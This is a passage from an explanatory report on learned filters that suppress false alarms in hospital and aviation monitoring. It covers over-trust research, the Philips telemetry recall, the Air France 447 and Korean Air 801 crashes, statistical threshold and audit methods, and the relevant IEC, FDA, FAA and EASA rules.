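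The share of false alerts may help explain why the two experiments differ. About 28% of alerts were false in the second pilot group, compared with 44% for the students whose aid was prone to false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the benefit might not last once most alerts are false. In an ICU, most usually are; Drew and colleagues judged 89% of the rhythm alarms they checked to be false. The pilot experiment therefore supports keeping a sensitive detector when most of its alerts are real, but it is weak evidence for keeping one on a ward where nine in ten alarms are false.

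The same experiment is also relevant to filters that lower an alert's priority instead of discarding it. With the less sensitive system, pilots detected conflicts much better when the alert was spoken (d′ of 2.14) than when the edge of the display changed colour (1.37). The gap almost disappeared with the more sensitive system. Adding a middle level of alert, for aircraft that might or might not come too close, did not generally help with either system, and it made steering slightly worse for pilots with the less sensitive one. A silent message or a "maybe" category keeps the information available, but people may use it less well than designers hope.

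### From the laboratory to a learned filter

None of these experiments on compliance and reliance used a learned filter. The participants were students or student pilots, the events to detect were common, and the aids made mistakes often enough for participants to learn what errors to expect. Conditions are very different with a hospital filter that rarely loses a real alert. The clinic studies of AccuRhythm used a real filter, but their published results cover alerts and workload estimates, not whether staff became less watchful. Over-trust in a filtered monitor is therefore a prediction based on studies of other kinds of automation.

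Autopilots are a partial comparison, since pilots who watch a reliable system for long periods can lose track of what it is doing. Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping pilots in the loop*, studied this in 24 cadet pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots flew an hour of cruise at each of three levels of automation while a headset recorded their brain activity. At intervals, a tablet turned red and played a sound, and the researchers timed how long the pilot took to touch it.

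A design similar to the one used in the autopilot research would suit an alert filter. Researchers could have nurses look after simulated patients for several hours, with or without a filter, and withhold the alarm for one real deterioration. The time until a nurse noticed would measure over-trust directly. The session would have to be long and missed alarms rare, or the nurses would learn to expect them.

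### When staff miss more than the filter

Over-trust may matter less than it seems, because staff already leave most alarms unanswered. Nurses on a general paediatric unit did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019). In intensive care, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before a training programme and 46.9% after it. If staff miss real alerts at similar rates, a filter that discards a few percent of real alerts but makes staff more attentive to the rest could leave fewer emergencies unanswered.

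Let a be the share of real alerts that staff answer without a filter, b the share they answer of those the filter shows them, and d the share the filter discards. Without the filter, 1 − a of real alerts go unanswered. With it, the share is 1 − (1 − d) × b. The filter reduces the total when

d < 1 − a ÷ b.

The table applies this to 1,000 real alerts, using two filters tested on the VTaC alarms. The cautious filter lost 1.5% of real alarms, and the other lost 8%.

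| Answered without filter (a) | Answered with filter (b) | Unanswered, no filter | Unanswered, 1.5% lost | Unanswered, 8% lost | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.9% | 86.7% | 311 | 146 | 202 | 20.5% |
| 93% | 96% | 70 | 54 | 117 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 10 | 20 | 85 | 0.5% |

The first row uses the response rates from Shanmugham and colleagues' simulated ward, and either filter would be a clear improvement. The second uses the rates at which Dixon and colleagues' students acted on true announcements from the aid prone to false alarms and from the perfect one, and only the cautious filter helps. The third row assumes, for illustration, that staff already answer nearly every real alert, and both filters make matters worse.

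The effect of filtering depends on how many real alerts staff answer now, but the rates that seem to favour filtering most cover all alarms, real or not. In the paediatric study with the 67% figure, which covered only nine nurses, the most common reason for not responding was a reassuring situation, such as a medical team already being in the room, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*. The Philadelphia nurses reached actionable alarms in under a minute on average, so their ward may be closer to the third row than to the first. Other wards do much worse, as the deaths linked to alarm fatigue indicate.

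A deteriorating patient often sets off several alarms, which further complicates the comparison. If a nurse has an independent 31.1% chance of missing each of three alarms, the nurse misses all three only 3% of the time. A filter's errors are less likely to be independent, because the three signals may look alike and it may discard them all for the same reason. A filter that lost 8% of emergencies in this way would do more harm than the overloaded nurse, even at the response rates in the first row. One that lost 1.5% would still do less harm, with about 1.7% of emergencies unanswered. Nurses' misses are not fully independent either, since a nurse who has dismissed a patient's first alarm may dismiss the next two as well.

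Over-trust could also lead nurses to miss emergencies that never trigger the detector, in addition to those the filter discards. Suppose there are 50 such emergencies alongside the 1,000 real alerts, and nurses normally find half of them on their rounds. If a quieter monitor led nurses to check less and find only a quarter, they would miss 12 or 13 more. That would offset most of the 16 emergencies that the cautious filter saves in the second row of the table.

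## What has happened when real events reached no one?

A system can have the data it needs to raise a real alert, yet the alert may reach nobody or stop too soon. Philips's heart-monitoring software failed to pass on some abnormal rhythms for two years. The stall warning on Air France flight 447 stopped sounding while the aircraft was stalling. Before Korean Air flight 801 crashed on Guam, the FAA had switched off a low-altitude warning there because it sounded too often. None of these cases is known to involve an autoencoder, but they show how dangerous it can be to lose flagged events.

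### Philips's heart monitors

Philips runs a US monitoring service for people who may have brief, intermittent heart rhythm problems. They wear a patch that records their ECG at home, and each recording goes through several steps:

1. The patch sends the ECG to Philips's monitoring software.
2. An algorithm identifies possible events, such as atrial fibrillation or a pause.
3. The software routes the events to a cardiology technician.
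4. The technician decides which events belong in the patient's report. Events that meet set criteria go to the clinician who ordered the monitoring without waiting for the report.

The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reports that some heart rhythm events never reached a technician between July 2022 and July 2024. They included atrial fibrillation, pauses, ventricular tachycardia and heart block, in which electrical signals don't pass properly from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones. Some met the criteria for notifying the clinician.

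According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), the immediate cause was that a step called "Secondary Analysis" had been disabled. The FDA lists the underlying cause as "use error", though it can still revise that finding, while Philips (2025) calls it a "software configuration issue". Neither explains who disabled the step or why.

It is also unclear whether the step was a filter, but when it was off, the software held events back instead of letting them all through. Designers of alert filters must likewise choose what happens when a filter crashes or someone turns it off. If the system then shows every alert, staff will be annoyed and will soon report the problem, but if it shows none, they may think their patients are well.

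The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. These reports don't prove that the fault caused the harm. A patient whose arrhythmia went unreported might have died of something else, or even if a doctor had known. The true number of people harmed could also be higher, because a doctor who never learned of an arrhythmia would have had little reason to connect a later stroke with the monitoring service.

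Neither the FDA nor Philips explains why the fault lasted two years, but it would have been hard for clinics to notice. Only some events went missing, so reports kept arriving, and a report without an arrhythmia looks like a normal result. The FDA's record lists about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers, about three units per customer. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* treats the units as patches. With so few patients each, most customers could not have spotted a drop in reported arrhythmias. They also had no unaffected version to compare with, because the service ran on a single copy of the software.

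Technicians might have noticed a lighter workload, but they could not have known which events were missing. Philips was in the best position to notice, since it could have compared the number of events its algorithm flagged with the number that technicians received. The fault affected software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so it seems to have remained through several updates.

Philips says it found the problem through "post market surveillance signals", meaning information about products already in use, but gives no details. The affected period ended in July 2024. The FDA says the letter to customers was dated 18 December, about five months later, but Fierce Biotech says it was November.

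Philips still had the recordings, so it offered to analyse them again. Clinics could log in to a website and choose to have this done for all, some or none of their patients. Philips left clinics to inform the patients. It would report any urgent events from the new analysis in a summary on the website, instead of through its usual channels for urgent events. If a clinic never logged in, a patient could therefore go uninformed a second time.

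### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders, and the account below follows its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle. An A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. On flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped the protection. The pilots then had to depend on a stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket.

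The warning used two rules:

1. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, treat the angle readings as invalid and give no warning.
2. Otherwise, sound the warning if the highest valid angle exceeds a limit, which depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.

The 60-knot rule exists because the angle sensors could set off spurious warnings when there is too little airflow for them to work, but on flight 447 the rule suppressed a correct warning.

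| Time | State of the aircraft | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:51 | Angle about 6° and rising, as the pilot raises the nose | Starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:45 | Angle above 40°, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, measured speeds invalid | Stops |
| About 2:12:17 | Pilot lowers the nose, the angle decreases and the speeds become valid again | Starts again soon afterwards |
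| 2:14:28 | The recordings end | |

The warning therefore stopped as the stall got deeper and returned when the pilot began to correct it. At least twice, he responded to its return by raising the nose, which increased the angle, lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning again. Nobody can know whether he thought the silence meant he was helping, but the warning gave him misleading feedback.

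The rule treated a low speed reading as a sign of bad data, but here it was a symptom of the emergency. In the last recorded values, the aircraft was moving forward over the sea at 107 knots and falling at about 108 knots. Ignoring wind, its actual airspeed was about 150 knots, well over the 60-knot limit. The measured speed had repeatedly dropped below 60 knots during the stall, probably because the probes face forward and the air was coming from far below. The designers assumed that a very low reading means too little airflow, which is reasonable in normal flight but wrong in a deep stall.

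A filter that discards alerts with high anomaly scores as artefacts could fail in the same way, showing staff alerts for moderate deterioration but not for the most severe.

Blocked probes had probably also cut the warning short earlier, through the second rule. Two warnings sounded for less than a second each shortly after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA calculated from the recorded angles that the warning should have continued for about two more seconds and then sounded again for another two. But the blocked probes gave falsely low speeds, which raised the limit to about 10°, well above the aircraft's actual angle. The crew heard only fragments of the warning, which may have made it seem less credible.

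The BEA attributed the crash more to the pilots' inappropriate control inputs, their confusion and their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude than to these silences. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the BEA judged that it was "doubtless already too late" to recover by the time the warning stopped. It also found that the warning's repeated starts and stops made it considerably harder for the captain, who had just returned from a rest, to understand the situation.

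Nuisance warnings may also have contributed. The BEA studied other flights that had lost reliable speed readings and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. On such flights, turbulence can briefly set off the warning without endangering the aircraft. Designers therefore had good reason to prevent spurious warnings, but they needed a rule that did not also silence the warning in a real stall.

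Three pilots were in the cockpit when the stall warning stopped, but none is recorded as mentioning it, either while it sounded or afterward. They had little chance of working out why it had stopped, because other alarms were sounding and the aircraft did not display the angle of attack. The BEA suggested that a permanently active stall warning might help in some conditions. According to the magazine Flying, it recommended in its final report reviewing how the warning works at very low airspeeds.

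### Korean Air 801

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three nautical miles from Guam's airport on the night of 6 August 1997. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

The airport's radar computer had a minimum safe altitude warning function, which compares an aircraft's current and predicted height with a safe minimum for its position. If the aircraft is too low, the function sounds an alarm and displays a message for the air traffic controller, who can warn the pilots. It was meant to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar.

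At Guam, controllers had been getting many alerts they considered false. In March 1993, staff there prepared new settings that limited the function to a ring between 54 and 55 miles from the radar. The FAA approved the change, and it took effect in February 1995. The ring covers only 3.6% of the original area:

(55² − 54²) ÷ 55² = 109 ÷ 3,025 ≈ 3.6%.

The airport and its approach path were in the other 96.4%. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit in the investigation, describes the change as intentional, "neither a fluke nor a malfunction," and made to eliminate nuisance alerts.

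FAA representatives told the NTSB that the change was meant to be temporary. When investigators asked for documents explaining it, the agency could not give the specific reasons. FAA evaluators had noticed the setting in July 1995, but they listed it as an "informational" item, which required no action, because no established policy covered it. New software in April 1996 kept the same setting. A second evaluation, four months before the crash, didn't mention it.

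After the accident, investigators simulated the flight with the original settings. The alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before impact, and the NTSB concluded that this was enough time to prevent the crash. But the aircraft had just switched to the airport tower's radio frequency, and the tower had no working radar display. So the radar controller would have had to call the tower controller, who would then have warned the crew.

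The alarm would have left little time to warn the crew, but enough. When it was due, the radar controller was on a call that ended eight seconds later, 56 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb 12 seconds before impact. Even if the controller had finished the call first, he would have had about 44 seconds to pass on the warning and get a response from the crew.

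Other evidence makes it less certain that the alarm would have saved the flight. A separate radar system displayed a low-altitude warning six seconds before impact, too late to help. The warning stayed on the screen for at least 23 seconds after the crash, but the controller was not monitoring the flight and did not notice it. The cockpit's own ground warning system called out "sink rate" about nine seconds before impact, and the first officer replied "sink rate okay". Still, the controller would have been less likely to miss an audible alarm than a message on a screen, and the crew might have taken a direct warning from the tower more seriously.

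The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, together with the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The NTSB also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by intentionally inhibiting the warning and managing the system poorly.

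The FAA restored the function 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, the inhibition would have spared them about 16,000 nuisance alerts between February 1995 and the crash, and probably more with the original settings. Under the cost rule, losing one real alert to avoid 16,000 nuisance alerts is acceptable only if missing the real one is less than 16,000 times as bad as dealing with a nuisance alert. Even a modest chance of saving 228 lives is surely worth more than avoiding 16,000 nuisance alerts.

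This calculation relies on hindsight because it uses the one airport where the crash happened. Another airport might have made the same change and never lost a real alert. Still, the FAA showed within 17 days of the crash that it had a better option than accepting every nuisance alert or switching the function off almost everywhere.

### A broken route, a validity rule and a deliberate choice

The three failures would have needed different kinds of checks. At Philips, the software did not work as the company intended, so sending a test event through the whole chain might have revealed the fault. The stall warning worked as its designers intended, so checking it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, someone had to ask what would happen to the speed readings in a deep stall. At Guam, the FAA knew that the warning was off, so it needed someone with the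 responsibility and authority to question whether it should stay off, rather than a technical test.

A learned alert filter could fail in all three ways. A software update could disconnect it, it could classify an extreme signal as an artefact, or managers could choose a stricter threshold after complaints and never review the decision. Losing few alerts in a test on recorded data would not rule out any of these failures unless the test included the full delivery route, the extreme signals and the threshold in actual use.

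Fixing one kind of failure can leave another in place. After the Guam crash, the NTSB wanted low-altitude alarms to sound in the tower as well as at the radar facility, so that a warning would no longer depend on a call between controllers. In September 1999, an FAA representative told the NTSB that Guam's tower was receiving the alarms, but about two weeks later the NTSB learned that it was not. The tower had the equipment, but an alarm would sound there only if the radar facility transferred electronic responsibility for the aircraft, which it did not do in practice. The FAA corrected this on 24 October, more than two years after the crash. The NTSB believed that, until it asked, the FAA either had not known about the problem or had not been dealing with it.

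### Why nobody complains about a missing alert

Somebody who hears a false alert checks it and finds nothing wrong, which gives them both a reason to complain and evidence to support the complaint. When a filter discards a real alert, the person who needed it doesn't know it existed.

In the example from the first section, a filter shows staff 90 false alerts and discards one real one. Staff could complain about any of the 90, but they could complain about the discarded alert only if they discovered the emergency another way. A manager who adjusted the filter in response to complaints could therefore hear up to 90 in favor of stricter filtering and perhaps none in favor of looser filtering. Each adjustment would leave fewer false alerts to complain about, but the manager still might not hear about the real alerts that were lost.

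In Guam, for example, controllers could hear the nuisance alerts, and the FAA changed the settings to remove them. Nothing visible went wrong for two and a half years, so the change must have looked like a success. After the FAA restored the function, the nuisance alerts returned and work on reducing them resumed.

Even serious harm may not lead anyone to suspect the filter. If a patient dies of the condition that the monitor was supposed to detect, the death will look like a result of the disease. A clinic may also welcome a drop in alerts, since the filter is meant to reduce them. The drop would look much the same if the filter had started removing real alerts or the software had stopped delivering them. Alert numbers can also fall for unrelated reasons, as they did in the Scottish clinics that Alexander and colleagues studied.

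Investigators could study all three cases because the data had been stored. Philips had kept the ECGs, and the FAA had radar records of flight 801. The BEA had to wait 23 months for search teams to recover flight 447's recorders from the seabed, and without them it could not have established exactly when the warning stopped. If a filter deletes both a discarded alert and the signal behind it, nobody can later audit the decision or find out what the patient's heart was doing.

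Missing feedback is a particular problem for a filter that is retrained on past alerts. Suppose a hospital retrains its filter every month, using nurses' responses to label alerts as real or false. The nurses respond only to alerts they see, so the discarded ones get no labels. If the filter wrongly discards every alert for an unusual but dangerous rhythm, the new training data will contain no examples of that rhythm, and retraining will not correct the error. If the hospital labelled all discarded alerts as false, retraining would reinforce the error.

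## How can the loss of real alerts be limited?

A hospital or airline that filters alerts has to look for the real ones it loses. It can test the filter on labelled alarms before using it, and later have experts review a random sample of the discarded alerts. Either check gives an upper limit on the loss but can't prove that the loss is zero. Reducing that limit requires more labelled alarms.

### Show, discard or defer

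Syed and Yasaei designed their filter for the ventricular tachycardia alarms in the VTaC collection. Their network gives each alarm a probability p of being real, and the filter compares p with two thresholds:

- if p is at or below the lower threshold, the filter discards the alarm;
- if p is at or above the upper threshold, the filter shows it;
- if p falls between them, the filter defers the alarm for review.

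With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.40, for example, the filter would discard an alarm with a p of 0.02, defer one at 0.20 and show one at 0.70. A second version also scores how reliable the signals are and discards an alarm only if that score is high enough. If the recording is poor, an alarm that looks false goes to review instead.

Deferring an alarm protects the patient only if somebody reviews it in time. The researchers did not test a review process, and they point out that deferring an alarm categorizes it but does not alert anyone. The simplest safe choice for a ward would be to sound deferred alarms as usual. In the test on 482 alarms, staff would then have heard 222, of which 61% were real, compared with 28% of all 482.

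### A limit with 95% confidence

Before choosing a lower threshold, Syed and Yasaei set a limit on the share of discarded alarms that were real, such as 5%. They then use labelled alarms to find a threshold that meets it:

1. They list the candidate thresholds in advance. The simpler version has 59. The version with the reliability score has 885, because it combines 59 thresholds for p with 15 for reliability.
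2. For each candidate, they count the labelled alarms it would discard, n, and how many of those were real, k.
3. From n and k they calculate an upper limit, u, for the true share of discarded alarms that are real.
4. They reject every candidate whose upper limit is above 5%.
5. From the candidates that remain, they pick the one that discards the most false alarms. If none remain, the filter discards nothing.

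The upper limit comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of finding k or fewer real alarms among n if the true share is u. The researchers find the value of u at which that chance falls to a chosen error level, δ:

Σ C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i alarms from n. If none of the discarded alarms was real, only one term remains:

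(1 − u)ⁿ = δ.

For a single threshold, δ, the allowed chance of wrongly accepting the threshold, is 5%. If 5% of discarded alarms were genuine, the chance of seeing none among 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 discarded alarms with no genuine ones among them are just enough to support a 5% limit on the share of discarded alarms that are genuine.

A threshold that breaks the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one test, but with 59 tests, the chance that at least one such threshold passes can be much higher. Picking the candidate that discards the most alarms then tends to select a threshold that discards too many. The researchers therefore divide this 5% chance by the number of candidates, which makes each test stricter. The table shows how many discarded alarms a candidate then needs to meet a 5% limit.

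| Candidates tried | Error level for each test | Alarms needed if none is real | Alarms needed if one is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 59 | 0.085% | 138 | 185 |
| 885 | 0.0056% | 191 | 242 |

The correction seems necessary. In 15 training runs, Syed and Yasaei also tried taking the largest threshold whose observed share was within 5%. On new alarms, the share calculated from the true labels exceeded 5% in 10 of the 15 runs. When they used the exact upper limit without dividing the error level, the share exceeded 5% in 3 of 14 runs. With the full correction, it stayed within 5% in all 14 runs that passed the test.

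But extra candidates can leave a designer with no usable threshold. In a stricter check, the researchers chose the threshold on one set of labelled alarms and tested it on another. With 885 candidates, 1 of 15 runs passed at the 5% limit, compared with 7 for 30 candidates. They estimate that every run would pass with about 4,000 labelled alarms for 885 candidates, or about 2,000 for 59. At a 1% limit, the simpler version might still fail some runs however many labelled alarms it had, because the network itself made too many mistakes in some runs.

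### What the limit allowed

The table gives the results for the simpler version. The small test used the 482 alarms in VTaC's official test set, 137 of them real. The larger experiment used all 5,037 alarms. The researchers trained the network on some parts of the data and tested it on another, repeating this until every alarm had been tested. In both experiments, they trained the network three times and averaged the results.

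| Test | Limit | False alarms removed | Real alarms lost | Share of discarded alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 74.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Small | 10% | 87.4% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Larger | 5% | 57.3% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Larger | 10% | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.2% |

At the 5% limit in the small test, the three networks lost 2, 3 and 1 of the 137 real alarms. These are good results, but the worst of them, 3 in 137, is still compatible with a true loss rate of about 6%.

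The guarantee also allows many more real alarms to be lost than the networks actually lost. The average network discarded 258 false alarms. It could also have discarded 13 real ones, nearly a tenth of all the real alarms, and real alarms would still have made up less than 5% of those discarded. The 5% limit would protect patients even less on a ward where a smaller share of alarms were real. If 100 of 1,000 alarms were real and the filter discarded three quarters of the false ones, it could also discard 35 of the real ones and still meet the limit.

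Something similar happened in the larger experiment, where the version with the reliability score lost 690 of 4,323 real alarms (16%) at the 10% limit, although only 6.8% of the alarms it discarded were real. (The total counts 1,441 alarms once for each of three trainings.) At the 5% limit, it lost 105. Syed and Yasaei therefore recommend judging their claims by the results at the 5% limit. A hospital offered any such guarantee should also ask what share of real alarms is lost.

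The 5% limit is an average over all alarms, so some groups can exceed it. About 6% of the test alarms came without a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal to check the ECG against. Of the 213 alarms discarded from this group, 16 were real (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 where all the signals were available (2.9%). The first group therefore exceeded the limit, even though the filter as a whole met it. These figures don't establish that real alarms in the first group were more likely to be discarded, because that depends on how many real alarms the group contained. The data also don't identify patients, hospitals or monitor makers, so nobody can check whether the filter does worse for a particular hospital or brand of monitor.

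The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, which is not quite true because the 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings, and alarms from the same recording share a patient and a device. When Syed and Yasaei repeated the analysis by resampling whole recordings, none of the pass or fail decisions changed, but they describe this check as approximate. They also used only stored alarms, from a collection that excludes alarms whose labels experts could not settle. A hospital with different patients would have to repeat the test on its own labelled alarms.

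### Auditing what the filter discards

The same formula works after installation. Each month, a reviewer takes a random sample of n discarded alerts, looks at the stored signals and counts the real ones. If there are none, (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives −n × ln(1 − u) = 3.0, and because −ln(1 − u) is close to u when u is small,

u ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If the reviewer finds no real alerts in a sample of 300, the sample therefore supports a limit of 1%. The limit rises to about 1.6% with one real alert and about 2.1% with two.

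Consider a home-monitoring service that discards 10,000 alerts a month, and assume that each review takes five minutes.

| Alerts reviewed, none real | Upper limit | Real alerts that the service might still be discarding each month | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |

A limit of 1% sounds strict, but 100 lost alerts a month may be a great many. Suppose the service also shows its clinics 500 real alerts a month. Losing 100 more would mean that it discards one in six of all real alerts. To be confident that it loses no more than 1% of them, it could afford only five among the 10,000, and it would have to review about 4,000 discarded alerts and find none real. (The 3 ÷ n rule would give 6,000, because it takes no account of the sample being a large part of the total.)

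Results from smaller audits can be combined if nothing changes between them. If the service reviewed 300 discarded alerts a month for a year without finding a real one, the 3,600 reviews would give an upper limit of about 0.08%, or eight real alerts lost a month. A new version of the filter, a new sensor or a different group of patients makes the old reviews poor evidence, and the count should start again.

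An audit of this size finds large failures quickly but can take months to find small ones. If the filter began to discard 100 real alerts a month, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it began to discard ten a month, the chance would be only 26% in any month, and the service would take about four months on average to find the first one.

The sample has to be random for the formula to work. Reviewing the discarded alerts closest to the threshold will probably find more mistakes per hour, which helps improve the filter, but 3 ÷ n then no longer applies. A random sample with no mistakes is also weak evidence about rare types of alert. If the service discards only 50 asystole alerts a month, a random 300 out of 10,000 discarded alerts will contain one or two of them, so it makes more sense to review all 50. Taking no more than one alert per patient would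 also stop a few noisy recordings from dominating the sample, though the 3 ÷ n limit would then apply more to patients than to alerts.

Reviewers can also miss real alerts. If they recognise only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 discarded alerts supports an upper limit of 1.25%, rather than 1%, on the share of discarded alerts that are real. Reviewers may also become careless after hundreds of false alerts in a row. Mixing in known real alerts, without telling reviewers which ones they are, would show how many they miss.

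None of this helps the patient whose alert the filter discarded last week. What an audit limits is how long a fault can last.

### What other safeguards cost

In a silent trial, the filter runs on live alerts and records which ones it would have discarded, but staff still receive all of them. The trial uses the ward's own sensors and software, which stored recordings can't reproduce. However, the filter doesn't reduce staff's workload during the trial, and experts have to label the alerts.

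A trial must last longer when real alerts are rarer. By the same rule of three, showing that the filter loses less than 1% of real alerts requires about 300 real alerts with none lost. The home-monitoring service would collect that many in under three weeks, but a unit with two real ventricular fibrillation alarms a month would need more than 12 years. A silent trial also can't measure over-trust, because staff still hear as many alarms as before.

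Sending discarded alerts to a review queue keeps them available, but staff still have to do much of the work. If a technician needed only 30 seconds for each of the 10,000 alerts, the queue would take 83 hours a month, about three times as long as the audit of 300. Reviewing an alert the next morning may be soon enough for a doubtful run of atrial fibrillation, but for a stopped heart it is hardly better than discarding the alert.

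A hospital can exempt the deadliest alarms from filtering and let through relatively few false ones if most of those alarms are true, as Drew and colleagues found for ventricular fibrillation. Staff would get roughly one false ventricular fibrillation alarm for every two real ones. But the exemption depends on the monitor identifying the rhythm correctly. If it labels ventricular fibrillation as ventricular tachycardia, the filter may still discard the alarm.

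Exempting poor recordings from the filter may also reduce the loss of real alerts. In Syed and Yasaei's larger experiment, alarms without a pulse signal made up about 3% of those the filter discarded at the 5% limit but 8% of the real ones it lost. Never discarding them would have given up little of the filter's benefit. Syed and Yasaei agree, but call the exemption a policy decision because the statistics don't require it.

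Showing staff how many alerts the filter has discarded takes little effort, and a large change in the number could reveal a broken filter. Our imaginary service discards about 333 alerts a day, so a count of 600 or zero would stand out. But if the filter began to discard three extra real alerts a day, the count would rise to about 336, well within ordinary variation. A count for each patient might be more useful, because a nurse who sees that the filter has discarded 40 alerts for one patient since midnight has a reason to check on that patient.

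The last safeguard is to switch the filter off automatically when its inputs change, for example after a sensor update or when a signal goes missing, and to show every alert until someone has checked the filter. The service's staff would then receive the extra 333 alerts a day, which would be unpleasant but hard to miss. An artefact filter is a harder case, because it would switch off when poor signals are producing the most false alerts.

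Syed and Yasaei's reliability score gives some idea of what such a switch could achieve. When they added slow drift to the recordings, the score fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the classifier's probability that an alarm was real hardly changed. So a program can detect a disturbance that barely affects the classifier's output. With bursts of noise in half the recordings, 1.6% of the alarms discarded by the version with the score were real, compared with 3.5% for the simpler version. It achieved this by discarding fewer alarms overall, and the researchers judged it more cautious, not better. A hospital might still want it if keeping real alarms matters more than reducing the total number.

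### The medical alarm standard

The main international standard for medical alarms is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60601-1-8. Its latest amendment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), defines a nuisance alarm signal as one that, in the view of a panel of experts, does more harm than the resulting action does good. This is close to the cost rule, but the amendment's definitions include no numbers. The amendment calls an alarm "clinically actionable" if experts would agree that staff must act to prevent harm within the time its priority implies.

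The amendment also distinguishes two kinds of network for carrying alarms. In one, each device confirms that the next has received the alarm, and the system raises a technical alarm if this confirmation fails. The other does not guarantee delivery and is not meant to be how staff first learn of a problem. Confirmed delivery guards against a broken connection like the one in a hospital's paging system, but it probably wouldn't detect the loss of an alarm that a filter discards by design, because no delivery has failed.

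Other clauses in the IEC standard cover logging, how staff can silence signals, and what manufacturers must disclose about delays and "intelligent" alarm systems, which would presumably include a learned filter. Hospitals can use the disclosures to learn what they are buying and the logs to carry out audits, but neither limits how many alarms are lost.

The standard dates from 2006, and a periodic review of it closed in March 2026. *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards and the 4th Edition*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, says that the alarm requirements will move into a new edition of the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which will also contain guidance on AI. A nearly complete draft is due in late 2028. The responsible committee aims to publish the new edition in 2030 and expects the first matching standard for a particular kind of equipment two years later (IEC, 2026).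 Regulators choose which standards to recognise, and the committee estimates that they recognise about a third of its standards.

### Clearance and changes in the United States

Software that filters alarms for patient care is normally a medical device under US law, so its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. For most monitoring software, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

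Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. A maker that wants to retrain its filter describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the plan is authorised, it can make those changes without a new submission each time. For an alert filter, a sensible plan would set the largest acceptable loss of real alarms for each kind of alarm and the number of labelled alarms needed to check it. A plan that required only higher overall accuracy would allow a new version to discard more real alarms, as long as it also discarded enough additional false ones.

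### Cockpit rules

The FAA's cockpit alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires designers to let pilots silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system. The control must not be so accessible that a pilot could use it by reflex. Once the pilot has silenced the alert, the cockpit must show clearly and unmistakably that the alert is off.

Under the accompanying FAA guidance, the manufacturer should document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. It should also assess what would happen if an alert failed at the same time as the system it was meant to warn about. For a learned filter, this means assessing what would happen if an engine caught fire and the filter discarded the warning.

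The requirement to show that an alert is off covers alerts that pilots silence, and the guidance recommends the same indication for alerts they inhibit by hand. Neither clearly extends to alerts inhibited automatically, as a learned filter would do. The guidance recommends that pilots be able to recall a message they have cleared if the condition persists, and a list of discarded alerts that pilots could recall in the same way would be a natural addition. The guidance is not mandatory, since a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the rule. It dates from December 2010, and the FAA still lists it as active.

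### European proposals

Europe is writing aviation rules for machine learning, but they are not yet in force. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning, so it would cover an autoencoder trained only on normal flights. The comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

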